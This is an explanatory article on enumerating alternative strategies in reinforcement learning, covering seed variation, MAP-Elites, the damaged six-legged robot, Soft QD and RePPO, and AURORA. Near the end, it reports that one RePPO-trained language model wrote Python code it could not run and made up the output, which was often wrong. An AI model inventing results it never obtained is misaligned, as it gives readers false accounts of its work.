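# Enumerating alternative solutions in reinforcement learning with quality-diversity search and saddle-point branching

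## What it means to enumerate the strategies a task allows

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and repeats this until the episode ends. The environment is everything the agent deals with, including the rules by which situations change and rewards arrive. A simulated robot might earn reward for moving forward quickly, and a game-playing program might earn it for scoring points. Most work in the field is about getting an agent to collect as much reward as possible. A smaller body of work is about how many different ways there are to collect it, and how to find them deliberately instead of accepting whichever one a training run produces.

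A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the usual way, as a function that takes a state of the environment and gives a probability for each action. In current practice the function is nearly always a neural network, and what it computes depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Many tasks discount later rewards, so that the quantity to maximise is

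J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is an average over the chance events in the environment and in the policy's own choices. J is a single number. Two policies can go to different places, do different things there and end up with the same J, and then the objective gives no reason to prefer either.

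Training starts from a network with random weights and improves it in small steps. The algorithm defines a loss, a number that should fall as the policy gets better (in the simplest case, the negative of the return), and computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way: θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and α for the size of the step. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives an example in which the network assigns three actions the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in some state, the agent takes the second, and a high return follows. The gradient step raises the probability of the second action in similar states by an amount that depends on the step. In a common design, each action has a score and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. A step of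 size one on the scores then changes the probabilities to roughly 0.14, 0.68 and 0.18.

The agent will now take the second action more often, so it will learn more about what follows that action and less about what follows the first, which might have led to something just as good. Early luck can therefore determine which action the agent settles on. Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Goodhart's law, diversity and a series of seemingly unrelated toy problems* that when two solutions have the same loss, gradient descent is likely to find only the one that is easier to reach.

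*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) lists sources of luck in both the environment (random transitions, starting conditions and noisy rewards) and the algorithm (the random actions an agent tries in order to explore and the random samples of experience used in each update). The initial weights are also random. A program draws all of these from a random-number generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. The training setup is everything else that defines the run: environment, reward, network, algorithm and settings. The usual way to see how much a setup's results vary is to run it with many seeds.

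### An invented maze

In an invented example, a maze has forty squares and an exit. In every square the agent can try to move in any of four directions, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the exit adds 100, with no discounting. The episode stops after fifty steps if the agent has not reached the exit. Four routes lead to the exit. Somebody trains an agent twenty times, changing only the seed.

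| Route | Steps | Return | Runs that end with this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 15 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| D | 12 | 88 | 0 |

Anyone who saw only the twenty trained agents would think the maze had two solutions. Route C is exactly as good as A and B, but none of the agents take it. Perhaps it begins with a turn that an agent moving at random seldom makes, and by the time an agent does make it, it is already much more likely to choose A.

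Even the maze has too many policies to list. There are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, that always make the same move in the same square. A ten-step route fixes the move in only ten of the forty squares, so 4³⁰ of these policies, about 10¹⁸, follow route A and differ only in what they would do in squares they never enter. A more useful list contains strategies, where a strategy is a class of policies that do the task in the same way under a stated measure of similarity. In the maze the measure is the route, which gives four strategies. If the measure were instead whether the agent leaves by the north side or the south, there might be two.

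Real tasks show the same pattern, although their possible solutions aren't laid out in advance. Hussing and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged "cheetah" to run, using an ordinary algorithm, and compared policies from three runs that all started from the same position. One began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. The comparison covers 25 steps, so it shows more about how the robots set off than how they run at speed. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) studied the treatment of patients with sepsis. Policies trained with different seeds agreed fairly well on intravenous fluids but disagreed on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, although their estimated values were similar. This example is less clear than the maze because the values are estimates, and two treatment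 policies with equal estimates may not be equally good for patients.

Policies that perform equally well in training can also differ in ways that matter later. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms in simulation to put a peg into a hole. Some seeds produced a policy that turned the peg round by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing and tended to fail on the physical robot. The team therefore trained several seeds, added noise to the actions of each resulting policy, and kept the policy that still succeeded most often. This selection helps only if at least one seed has found a sturdier strategy, and repeated seeds often miss strategies the task allows.

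### Permitted, near-optimal, returned by training

The maze has three sets of policies in it, and much confusion about diversity comes from sliding between them.

The largest set contains every policy the environment permits. Most of these policies are useless, such as one that pushes against a wall for fifty steps and ends with a return of −50.

Inside it lies the set of near-optimal policies, those whose return falls short of the best by no more than some margin ε. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, define it as

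{π ∈ F : V* − V^π ≤ ε}

where V^π is the policy's return (V for value), V* is the best return any policy can get, and F is the class of policies under consideration. Both ε and F are choices. With a margin of 1 point, routes A, B and C qualify in the maze; with a margin of 5, D does too. So does a policy that picks between A and C at random each time, which means that one policy can contain more than one strategy. As for F, Shihab and colleagues allow it to be all policies, or only the deterministic ones, or only those that a specified training pipeline produces, and they warn that the first may hold many more near-optimal behaviours than the last.

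They also build an extreme case to show how little the return can reveal. An environment has M parallel branches and gives a reward of 1 at every step whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal. Each of M candidate policies takes an unusual action on a different branch and otherwise acts like the rest. When M is 1,000, an auditor who can look up a policy's action in only one state at a time needs at least 949 look-ups to identify the right candidate with 95% confidence. The case is deliberately hard. If each look-up revealed more about the policy, the audit could be easy even with an enormous number of candidates.

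The remaining set contains the policies that the training setup returns, each with a probability. Hussing and colleagues treat the trained policy as a random variable, the outcome of one run of the algorithm. In the maze, the obvious estimates are 0.75 for route A and 0.25 for route B, but twenty runs are too few to make them precise. Because no run produced route C, we also cannot tell whether it is impossible for this setup or only rare.

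This distribution can include policies outside the near-optimal set, because runs can fail. It also changes with the training setup, even when the task stays the same. Hussing and colleagues mainly propose a method for making runs more alike. The agent acts more randomly wherever two of its internal estimates of future reward disagree, and less randomly as they converge. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this cut the divergence between independently trained policies by about two orders of magnitude at comparable return. The cheetahs now all started with the same wide jump. Hops and walks were still possible ways to start, but the new training setup no longer produced them.

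So a search that finds route C proves that C exists and is as good as A, but not that the original training setup would ever produce an agent that takes it. That is enough for someone who wants a spare route in case A is blocked. Predicting what the next training run might produce also requires knowing how likely each strategy is, and without those probabilities a long list of strategies can mislead as easily as a short one.

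### Weights and behaviour

Searching for different policies requires defining difference in either parameter space or behaviour space. A point in parameter space is a full setting of the network's weights. A point in behaviour space describes what the policy does, such as its route, its gait, or the share of time it spends in each state. Training moves through parameter space, but the strategies of interest are regions of behaviour space, and the distance between two policies in one space does not reliably indicate their distance in the other.

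Networks with very different weights can behave identically. As Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, swapping two hidden units of a network, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A single layer of 64 interchangeable units has 64! orderings, about 10⁸⁹, and they all give the same policy. Duplicates can also arise without relabelling. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks from different seeds to imitate one expert. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, to confirm that some of the networks behaved identically throughout the task, even though they differed in which inputs they relied on most. Comparing only the networks' internals would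 therefore have counted the same strategy several times.

Scattering points at random in parameter space is therefore a bad way to look for strategies. According to Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, random weights tend to give policies that behave similarly and often explore very little. They generated large collections of policies, kept only those whose actions differed most from their neighbours', and trained a second network to compress each policy into a few numbers while preserving its actions. In the most extreme case, they compressed 121,801 weights into one number. For large networks on the standard version of a toy task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, policies rebuilt from one number performed as well as the originals. On a variant that rewarded height, they recovered between 39% and 78% of the originals' performance. Tenedini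 and colleagues attribute these weak results to the collection containing few good policies for that variant. The weights are therefore redundant, but a map of behaviours built from samples can miss the rare ones that an enumeration is meant to find.

A small change in a policy's weights can also cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose the maze agent always makes its most probable move, and at one junction it gives left a probability of 0.51 and right 0.49. A tiny change in the weights can reverse the two and send the agent along a different route to the exit. For simulated robots, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* that one update to a policy's weights can lead to a wide range of returns. Jabs and colleagues measured the spread by updating the same policy with different small samples of experience. Under PPO, a common gradient-based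 algorithm, the resulting returns had a standard deviation of about 106 for a four-legged robot and about 799 for a two-legged walker. Returns are only a proxy here, because a walker that falls over has changed its behaviour without finding a new strategy.

How much a policy's weights can change before its behaviour breaks also depends on how it was trained. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) shifted the weights of trained policies in random directions and measured how large a shift made half the copies fail the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which try out randomly altered copies of a network, tolerated the largest shifts, while those trained with PPO tolerated only very small ones. The study also measured a population's diversity both by the distance between its members' weights and by how often two members choose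 different actions in the same state. A population can score high on one measure and low on the other.

Methods for finding further strategies change different parts of training. Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of policies. In the version *AutoQD* (2025) describes, the search divides behaviour space into cells and tries to fill each cell with the best policy of that kind. Other methods add a reward for behaving differently from other policies. Others add a constraint, for example by requiring a new policy to differ from those already found or to earn a return within a margin of the best. Ridge Rider, which Pacchiano and colleagues helped to develop, changes the direction of descent. It starts at a point where the gradient is zero and follows several separate downhill directions from there, whereas ordinary gradient descent would almost always follow just one.

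## MAP-Elites: keeping the best policy of each kind

In the maze, an algorithm that only maximises return would discard route D once it had found route A, because D's return is two points lower. MAP-Elites would keep both. It sorts policies into kinds and compares each policy only with others of its kind, so it keeps a slow but unusual solution until it finds a better one of the same kind. The name stands for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". In biology, a phenotype is an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes, and an elite here is the best solution of its kind found so far.

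Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set the method out in detail. The user supplies a function f that gives a policy's quality, which in reinforcement learning is usually its return. The user also supplies a function b that gives the policy's behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises how the policy behaves. Cutting the range of each number into intervals divides the descriptor space into cells, and the archive has room for one policy per cell. The search then runs like this:

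1. Generate some random policies, run each one in the environment, and put it in the cell that matches its descriptor. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick one of the stored policies at random, each with the same chance.
3. Copy it and change some of the copy's parameters at random. This is a mutation.
4. Run the copy and record its quality and its descriptor.
5. If the matching cell is empty, or its occupant is worse, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it. Go back to step 2.

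The copy doesn't have to land in its parent's cell. It competes with whatever policy already occupies the cell where it lands.

### Five cells, five mutations

In a hypothetical example, each policy controls a one-legged robot. A policy's descriptor is the share of time the robot's foot is on the ground, and its quality is the distance the robot covers in one trial. Cell 1 holds policies with 0–20% contact, cell 2 those with 20–40%, and so on up to cell 5.

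| Step | Parent | New policy | Result | Cells filled | Sum of qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 85%, 2 m and 70%, 3 m | Fill cells 5 and 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | Cell 5 | 90%, 4 m | Replaces the 2 m policy in cell 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | Cell 4 | 45%, 1 m | Fills cell 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | Cell 5 | 65%, 2 m | Loses to the 3 m policy in cell 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 75%, 6 m | Replaces the 3 m policy in cell 4 | 3 | 11 |
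| 5 | Cell 3 | 30%, 5 m | Fills cell 2 | 4 | 16 |

The policy from step 2 travels only 1 m, and most optimisers would drop it. MAP-Elites keeps it because cell 3 contains nothing better, and mutated copies of this policy become the two best in the archive.

Coverage is the share of cells that hold a policy, so it ends at 4/5, or 80%. The last column is the QD-score (QD for quality-diversity), which Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, write as

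QD-score = Σ_c max{ f(θ) : b(θ) ∈ c }

where the sum runs over the filled cells c, and θ stands for a policy's parameters.

An archive with two policies of 8 m each also has a QD-score of 16, so the score mixes how many kinds there are with how good they are. The score also assumes that qualities are positive. In the maze, a policy that runs out of time has a return of −50, and storing it in an empty cell would lower the score. A user can avoid this by adding a constant to every return, but a larger constant makes each extra filled cell add more to the score. To calculate coverage, Mouret and Clune divide the number of filled cells by the number that can be filled, though usually nobody knows which cells those are. If no one-legged robot can move with its foot down less than 20% of the time, the coverage in the example is 100%, not 80%.

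### The first experiments

Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on small neural networks that took an eight-pixel "retina" as input and classified whether there was an object on both the left and the right. Quality was the share of correct answers over all 256 patterns. The descriptor consisted of a network's total connection cost and how far the network split into separate modules. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites covered more of the map than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, and an earlier diversity method called novelty search with local competition. It also found better single networks than the evolutionary algorithm, even though that algorithm optimized only quality. Mouret and Clune attribute this to the problem being deceptive, meaning that the way to the best solutions leads through worse ones. When they traced four elites back to their origins, the lines of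 descent covered long distances on the map, much as the good policies in the example descend from the 1 m policy.

They also evolved soft virtual robots out of blocks of muscle, soft tissue and stiff "bone". In earlier work, evolution rarely used bone, even after researchers tried many settings to encourage it. Here the two descriptor numbers were the share of bone and the share of space filled, so the archive had cells for every amount of bone. In one series of designs, as the amount of bone increased, a fast, two-legged, rabbit-like robot gave way to a slow one like a turtle with a heavy shell.

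However, when a run filled a cell, its policy there fell further short of the best known one for that cell, on average, with MAP-Elites than with the ordinary evolutionary methods, probably because MAP-Elites spread the same number of evaluations over many more cells. The quality recorded for a cell is therefore a lower bound on how good that kind of solution can be.

On a real, flexible arm with three motors, MAP-Elites found high positions for the arm's tip across the whole width of its reach in 640 trials. A regular grid of 729 trials found only a few points in the hardest part. But Mouret and Clune call all these data preliminary, and for the soft robots they had only eight finished runs of MAP-Elites, seven of one competitor and five of the other. The results are better evidence that the algorithm produces wide archives than that it beats the alternatives.

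### A robot with 13,000 ways to walk

In the best-known use of the algorithm, a six-legged robot learns to walk again after it is damaged. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues controlled the robot's motors with regular rhythms instead of a neural network. Thirty-six numbers set how far, when and for how long each joint swings. Each can take 21 values, which gives about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible controllers.

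The descriptor had six numbers, each the share of time that one leg was in contact with the ground. Rounding each to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 gave 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Quality was the distance the simulated robot walked in five seconds. Mutation changed each of the controller's 36 numbers to a random value with 5% probability, so a copy usually differed from its parent in about two of them. The search started with 400 random controllers and ran 40 million evaluations in all, which took roughly two weeks on one multi-core computer. By the end, the archive held about 13,000 gaits.

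All of this happened before any damage, in a simulation of an intact robot. When the real robot then loses a leg, the archive's speeds are wrong for many gaits but still useful as a first guess. The robot tries the most promising gait, measures its speed, and corrects its predictions for gaits with similar descriptors:

μ(x) = P(x) + Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · (mᵢ − P(xᵢ))

Here x is a descriptor and P(x) is the speed stored in the archive. The sum runs over the gaits the robot has tried so far, mᵢ is the speed it measured for gait i, and the weight wᵢ(x) is larger the closer gait i is to x. If a gait that relies on the missing leg fails, the predictions for similar gaits fall, and the robot tries gaits from a different part of the archive. The rule for choosing the next gait also gives a small bonus to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The robot stops when a gait it has tried reaches 90% of the highest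 speed still predicted.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait from the archive (m/s, median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot needed a median of eight trials and 66 seconds to recover. Cully and colleagues ran each condition 40 times, using eight separately built archives. A standard search of the same type found no working gait when it searched the 36 numbers directly, without an archive, so the quick recovery depends on the archive.

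### What an empty cell can mean

About 2,600 of the robot's 15,625 cells stayed empty. Mouret and Clune write that a cell may be empty because no solution has that behaviour or because the search failed to find one that exists.

People are not very good at guessing which cells can be filled. One of the robot's cells was for gaits in which none of its six feet ever touch the ground, and the team assumed that nothing could fill it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, reports that the search filled it with a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with its feet in the air. In another story, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box, and then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open. They expected only clumsy pushes. The search found a way to strike the box so that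 it forced the gripper's fingers apart and lodged between them, which let the arm carry it.

A filled cell thus proves that its behaviour is possible in the simulator, though not necessarily outside it. The soft-robot archives, for example, contained an odd strip of fast designs only one block thick, which seem to have exploited a quirk of the physics program. An empty cell is much weaker evidence that its behaviour is impossible. Suppose a cell has a 50% prior chance of being fillable. If the search fills 90% of the fillable cells, finding this one empty lowers the chance to about 9%. If the search fills only 30%, the chance is still about 41%.

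Nobody knows the fill rate. Comparing repeated runs shows how often one run misses cells that another fills, but it leaves out cells that every run misses. The runs also aren't independent checks, because they share the same starting method, mutations and type of controller. The robot's 36 numbers can describe only steady rhythms with one beat per second. If a cell requires a behaviour outside this class, it will stay empty however long the search runs, though a different controller might fill it at once.

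### The elites' corner of parameter space

Mutating stored policies works better than drawing new ones at random, and one reason may be that good policies of different kinds have a lot in common. All fast gaits might need good balance, for example. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, gave the name "elite hypervolume" to the part of parameter space that contains the best solution of every cell, and tested whether it is small. They ran MAP-Elites on a mathematical function of 100 variables, an arm with 12 joints and the six-legged robot, and tracked two quantities:

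- the spread, which is the average distance from an elite to its nearest neighbour, as a fraction of the largest possible distance;
- the similarity, which is 1 minus the average distance between all pairs of elites, again as a fraction of the largest possible distance.

The spread fell in all three tasks. For the function and the arm, the similarity also rose, so the elites were gathering in one region. For the six-legged robot, the similarity did not rise between 250,000 and 500,000 evaluations. Its elites had close neighbours but were not close to one another overall, and Vassiliades and Mouret conclude that they seem to lie in several separate clusters.

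Some of this concentration could come from the search rather than the problem. All the elites in a run descend from a few random starting points, and the four whose ancestry Mouret and Clune traced came from the same one. When the elites do form a single cluster, a search can exploit it. Vassiliades and Mouret proposed a mutation that shifts a copy along the line between its parent and another elite, which makes the copy more likely to stay in the good region. They did not expect the robot's elites to be easy to exploit this way, since a line between two clusters can pass through many bad gaits. Clusters also give a more specific reason for empty cells, which is that small mutations may never reach gaits that exist only in a cluster far from every stored policy.

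### From 36 parameters to a million

The networks in current reinforcement learning are much larger than the robot's controller. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks of 1.69 million weights each to play Atari video games from the screen image. Random mutation works poorly on networks this large, because a random step in a space of n dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length in any one chosen direction, such as the direction in which return rises fastest. That fraction is one-sixth for the controller's 36 parameters, but 1/1,300 for 1.69 million weights. A longer step doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all of the extra length goes in other directions and may break the policy. Some of the networks that Nisioti and colleagues trained failed after even very small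 random shifts. A large archive would also be hard to store, since 15,625 Atari networks would contain about 26 billion weights.

One solution is to combine many random guesses. Evolution strategies do this by moving a policy towards the better of its altered copies, which amounts to following a rough estimate of the gradient. ME-ES (2020) uses such steps to fill a MAP-Elites archive with neural networks. CMA-MAE (2023) also learns which parameters to change together, and it relaxes the rule for entering a cell. A new policy must exceed the cell's threshold, which then rises only part of the way to that policy's quality. This lets the search keep improving a promising region for a while, whereas under the usual rule it would move on to look for empty cells.

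The other approach is to use the gradients that reinforcement learning already provides. PGA-MAP-Elites, from 2021, trains an extra network, the critic, to predict future reward. Hedayatian and colleagues ran a version that made 300 new policies each round, half by mutation and half by taking 100 gradient steps towards higher predicted return. The gradient steps improve policies but don't aim at any particular cell, so new kinds of policy have to come mainly from mutation. A descendant, DCRL-ME, adds gradient steps towards a requested descriptor.

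### Soft QD: replacing the cells with repulsion

These methods all still fill cells, which becomes a problem when the descriptor has many numbers. Dividing the range of each of 16 numbers into ten intervals would give 10¹⁶ cells. The number of cells can be fixed in advance, but then each cell covers so much behaviour that a small change to a policy rarely moves the policy into a new cell.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis therefore dropped the cells. They treat each policy as a lamp that lights up the descriptor space around it, more brightly the better the policy is. At a point b, the light from a population of N policies is

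v(b) = maxₙ fₙ · exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

where fₙ and bₙ are the quality and descriptor of policy n, and σ sets how far the light reaches. The Soft QD Score is the total light, that is, the integral of v over the whole space. As σ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid, up to a constant factor.

The integral is hard to maximise directly, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises a simpler quantity that never exceeds it (again up to a constant factor):

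S = Σₙ fₙ − Σ_{i<j} √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

The first sum rewards quality. The second subtracts a penalty for each pair of policies that behave alike, and ℓ sets the distance at which the penalty fades. If two policies with qualities 4 and 9 behave identically, the penalty is √(4 × 9) = 6 and S = 13 − 6 = 7. At a distance of ℓ, the penalty falls to about 2.2 and S rises to 10.8. At 2ℓ, the penalty is only about 0.1. Moving two policies apart therefore raises S, and the effect is strongest when both are good, so two poor policies can improve first and separate later.

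Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared SQUAD with several archive methods on tasks outside reinforcement learning. On a test function with a four-number descriptor, the gradient-based relatives of CMA-MAE did slightly better than SQUAD. With 16 numbers, SQUAD had the highest averages, but its lead in QD-score over the best of these relatives was not statistically significant. On a task with a five-number descriptor, rebuilding a picture out of coloured circles, SQUAD's solutions had a mean quality of 83.4, against 74.8 for the same competitor. They were also more varied, scoring 5.5 against 3.9 on the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours in a collection. Yet both methods, the best on this task, filled less than 6% of the cells in a reference archive.

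SQUAD requires calculating how a small change in the parameters affects both quality and descriptor. A program can do this exactly for a picture made of circles, but usually not for a policy in a simulator.

### RePPO: a small population trained with PPO

RePPO, short for Repulsive Population Policy Optimization, is Hedayatian and colleagues' way round this obstacle. It works for descriptors that, like the return, add up over time:

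b(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ m(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where m(s, a) is a list of signals that the agent emits at each step, such as whether each foot is on the ground. The methods that estimate the gradient of a return can then estimate the gradient of the descriptor too, because m behaves like a reward. Following the gradient of S turns out to be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning in which policy k has its own reward:

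r̃ₖ = Wₖ · r + cₖ · m

with

Wₖ = 1 − ½ Σ_{i≠k} √(fᵢ/fₖ) · eₖᵢ

cₖ = Σ_{i≠k} (2√(fₖfᵢ)/ℓ²) · eₖᵢ · (bₖ − bᵢ)

where eₖᵢ = exp(−‖bₖ − bᵢ‖²/ℓ²) measures how much policies k and i overlap. The vector cₖ points away from the policies that behave like k. If most of the others keep their left foot down, policy k earns a little extra for lifting it.

The exact formula can reward policies for doing the task badly, because Wₖ can become negative. Suppose four equally good policies behave almost identically, which is common early in training. Each has three neighbours with an overlap near 1, so Wₖ is about 1 − 3/2 = −½. When Hedayatian and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with this formula, the best policy reached a return of only 282. RePPO instead sets Wₖ to 1, limits the strength of the repulsion and counts only the nearest neighbours. It no longer follows the gradient of S exactly, but its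 best policy reached a return of about 8,300.

The main comparison used four simulated bodies and described each gait by how often each foot touched the ground. RePPO trained 32 policies together. "Separate PPO" trained 32 policies with the repulsion switched off, which is the same as running PPO with 32 seeds. Each entry gives the mean return, followed by the Vendi Score. The comparison left out policies whose return was below 10% of the best known return, or below 25% for the four-legged Ant.

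| Body | RePPO | Separate PPO | DCRL-ME | PGA-MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,011; 1.8 | 3,683; 1.1 | 1,174; 2.7 | no policy qualified |
| HalfCheetah | 4,419; 6.0 | 9,125; 1.0 | 4,471; 5.6 | 1,972; 3.8 |
| Humanoid | 6,130; 6.4 | 6,744; 1.3 | 4,263; 3.3 | 2,026; 1.4 |
| Walker2D | 4,035; 4.6 | 6,191; 1.2 | 3,214; 5.2 | 1,391; 3.6 |

The column for separate PPO shows that 32 seeds produced little more than one way of moving, by this measure. RePPO produced several, but its mean return was lower, by amounts ranging from small for the humanoid to about half for HalfCheetah. The return of its best policies fell much less.

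Without the cut-off, two of the archive methods look far more diverse than RePPO on Ant. Hedayatian and colleagues inspected those archives and found that many of the policies stood almost still and filled different cells by holding different legs off the ground. A filled cell may not contain a way of doing the task, which is why other methods require every policy to stay near-optimal. An empty cell also doesn't show that no good policy of that kind exists. On Ant, PGA-MAP-Elites and a large-scale version of CMA-MAE both ended without a single policy above the cut-off. Someone who saw only those archives might have concluded that the body couldn't walk fast, but plain PPO reached a return of more than 4,300.

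In the Atari tests, RePPO trained eight policies per game. Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, is close to a real instance of the maze's route C. In each of five repetitions, all eight policies trained separately with PPO patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some policies into shallower water, and in four of the five repetitions its best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every separately trained one. The average best score was 3,382 with RePPO, compared with 1,907 for separate training, so the usual setup had missed a better strategy. However, the researchers had helped the search by including depth in the descriptor they chose for this game. In Boxing, Asterix and Ms. Pac-Man, RePPO's populations were also more varied than the separately trained ones, but the best scores were about the same.

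A population of eight or 32 policies is too small to cover a whole behaviour space, and Hedayatian and colleagues recommend archives for anyone who wants exhaustive coverage. If a behaviour is missing from a population this small, that is even weaker evidence than an empty archive cell that no policy can produce it, since the population may have had too few policies to include it.

They also used RePPO to fine-tune two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, on mathematics problems, with five versions of each. The descriptor measured how much a correct solution used Python code, explicit checking, mathematical notation, and lists or headings. For Qwen3, 41.3% of answers were correct, compared with 42.3% for versions trained separately. For Granite, the figures were 55.0% and 56.0%. The RePPO versions' styles were much easier to tell apart than those of the separately trained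 versions. For Qwen3, a simple classifier identified which version wrote a solution 82% of the time, compared with 41% for separate training and 20% for guessing.

The versions differed mostly in how they presented their solutions. With 40 attempts per problem spread over the five versions, the RePPO populations solved 71.5% and 79.1% of the problems, and the separately trained ones solved 71.3% and 79.3%, so the new styles helped solve hardly any new problems. One version of Qwen3 learned to add Python code, nearly always after it had solved the problem in words. It could not run the code and made up the output, which was right only about half the time. On a problem about seating six girls and two boys in a row, all five versions counted the arrangements the same way.

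## Deciding which differences between policies count

RePPO varied how Qwen3 wrote up the seating problem but not how it counted the arrangements. The descriptor did not measure the mathematical argument, so a solution that counted the arrangements differently would have earned nothing extra.

If the descriptor for a simulated humanoid is the share of time each foot is on the ground, it ignores what the arms do. One policy may walk with its arms swinging and another with its arms held out to the sides. If both keep each foot down 60% of the time, they belong in the same cell, and MAP-Elites keeps whichever has the higher return. The second policy may be slower on flat ground but much better on a narrow beam. If return depends on speed on flat ground, the search will discard that policy and the archive will keep no record of it.

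Averages also leave out timing. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a four-legged robot with the foot-contact descriptor (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3). It uses its left feet far more than its right, so it may be limping. But a two-legged robot with the descriptor (0.5, 0.5) could be stepping left and right in turn or hopping with both feet together. To tell these gaits apart, someone has to think of adding another number, such as the share of time both feet are down, which is 0 for stepping and 0.5 for hopping.

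People usually choose a descriptor with a use in mind. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, describe two common choices for the same six-legged robot. Foot contact is used to find many ways of walking fast, so that the robot can recover after damage. The robot's position after three seconds is used to find ways of reaching many different places, which helps with navigation. Neither archive is a general list of the robot's strategies.

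With hand-written descriptors, someone looking for new strategies has to say in advance how they would differ from the known ones. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which is about searching for new sounds, also criticizes these descriptors because writing them takes expertise and they can miss important relationships. Hand-written descriptors do produce surprises, like the robot that walked on its elbows, but the archive had a cell for that gait only because the team had already decided that foot contact mattered.

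### AURORA: learning the descriptor from sensor data

AURORA, which Grillotti and Cully (2021) describe in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, asks the user for raw sensor data instead of a descriptor. It relies on an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder squeezes the data into a short code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the data from the code. Training reduces the rebuilding error, so the code comes to hold whatever helps most with rebuilding. The search goes as follows:

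1. Start with random policies and an untrained autoencoder.
2. Mutate stored policies, run the copies and record their sensor data. The encoder's code for that data is the copy's descriptor.
3. Store a copy if its descriptor is far enough from all the others, or if it improves on its nearest neighbour.
4. From time to time, retrain the autoencoder on the data from every stored policy, and recompute all the descriptors.
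5. Also from time to time, take every policy out of the archive and try to put it back under the current distances. Return to step 2.

The code has no fixed range, so AURORA uses a minimum distance d between neighbours instead of a grid. It adjusts d to keep the number of stored policies, n, near a target N:

d ← d × (1 + K(n − N))

where K sets the strength of the correction. In one task, a small robot drives through a maze, and the sensor data is a colour picture taken from above at the end of the run. The picture has 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, which the encoder reduces to ten. Retraining takes place after 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150 iterations, and so on at growing intervals.

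Retraining and re-sorting can remove good policies. Suppose the minimum distance is 0.3, and retraining moves two policies' descriptors from 0.5 apart to 0.2 apart. Only one of the policies may be readmitted to the archive, although neither has changed, and a later retraining that would have separated them again doesn't restore the other. When Grillotti and Cully re-sorted the archive every 500 iterations instead of every ten, the minimum distance sometimes grew too large between re-sorts. Each re-sort then deleted many policies at once, and the final coverage was lower. Retraining too rarely also reduced coverage, most visibly for a six-legged robot.

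The learned measure also depends on the order in which the search finds policies. With a code of only two numbers, some maze policies that finished close together had codes far apart. A new autoencoder trained on the same final archive produced a more orderly map. Two runs of AURORA can therefore produce different measures of which policies are alike, making their archives hard to compare.

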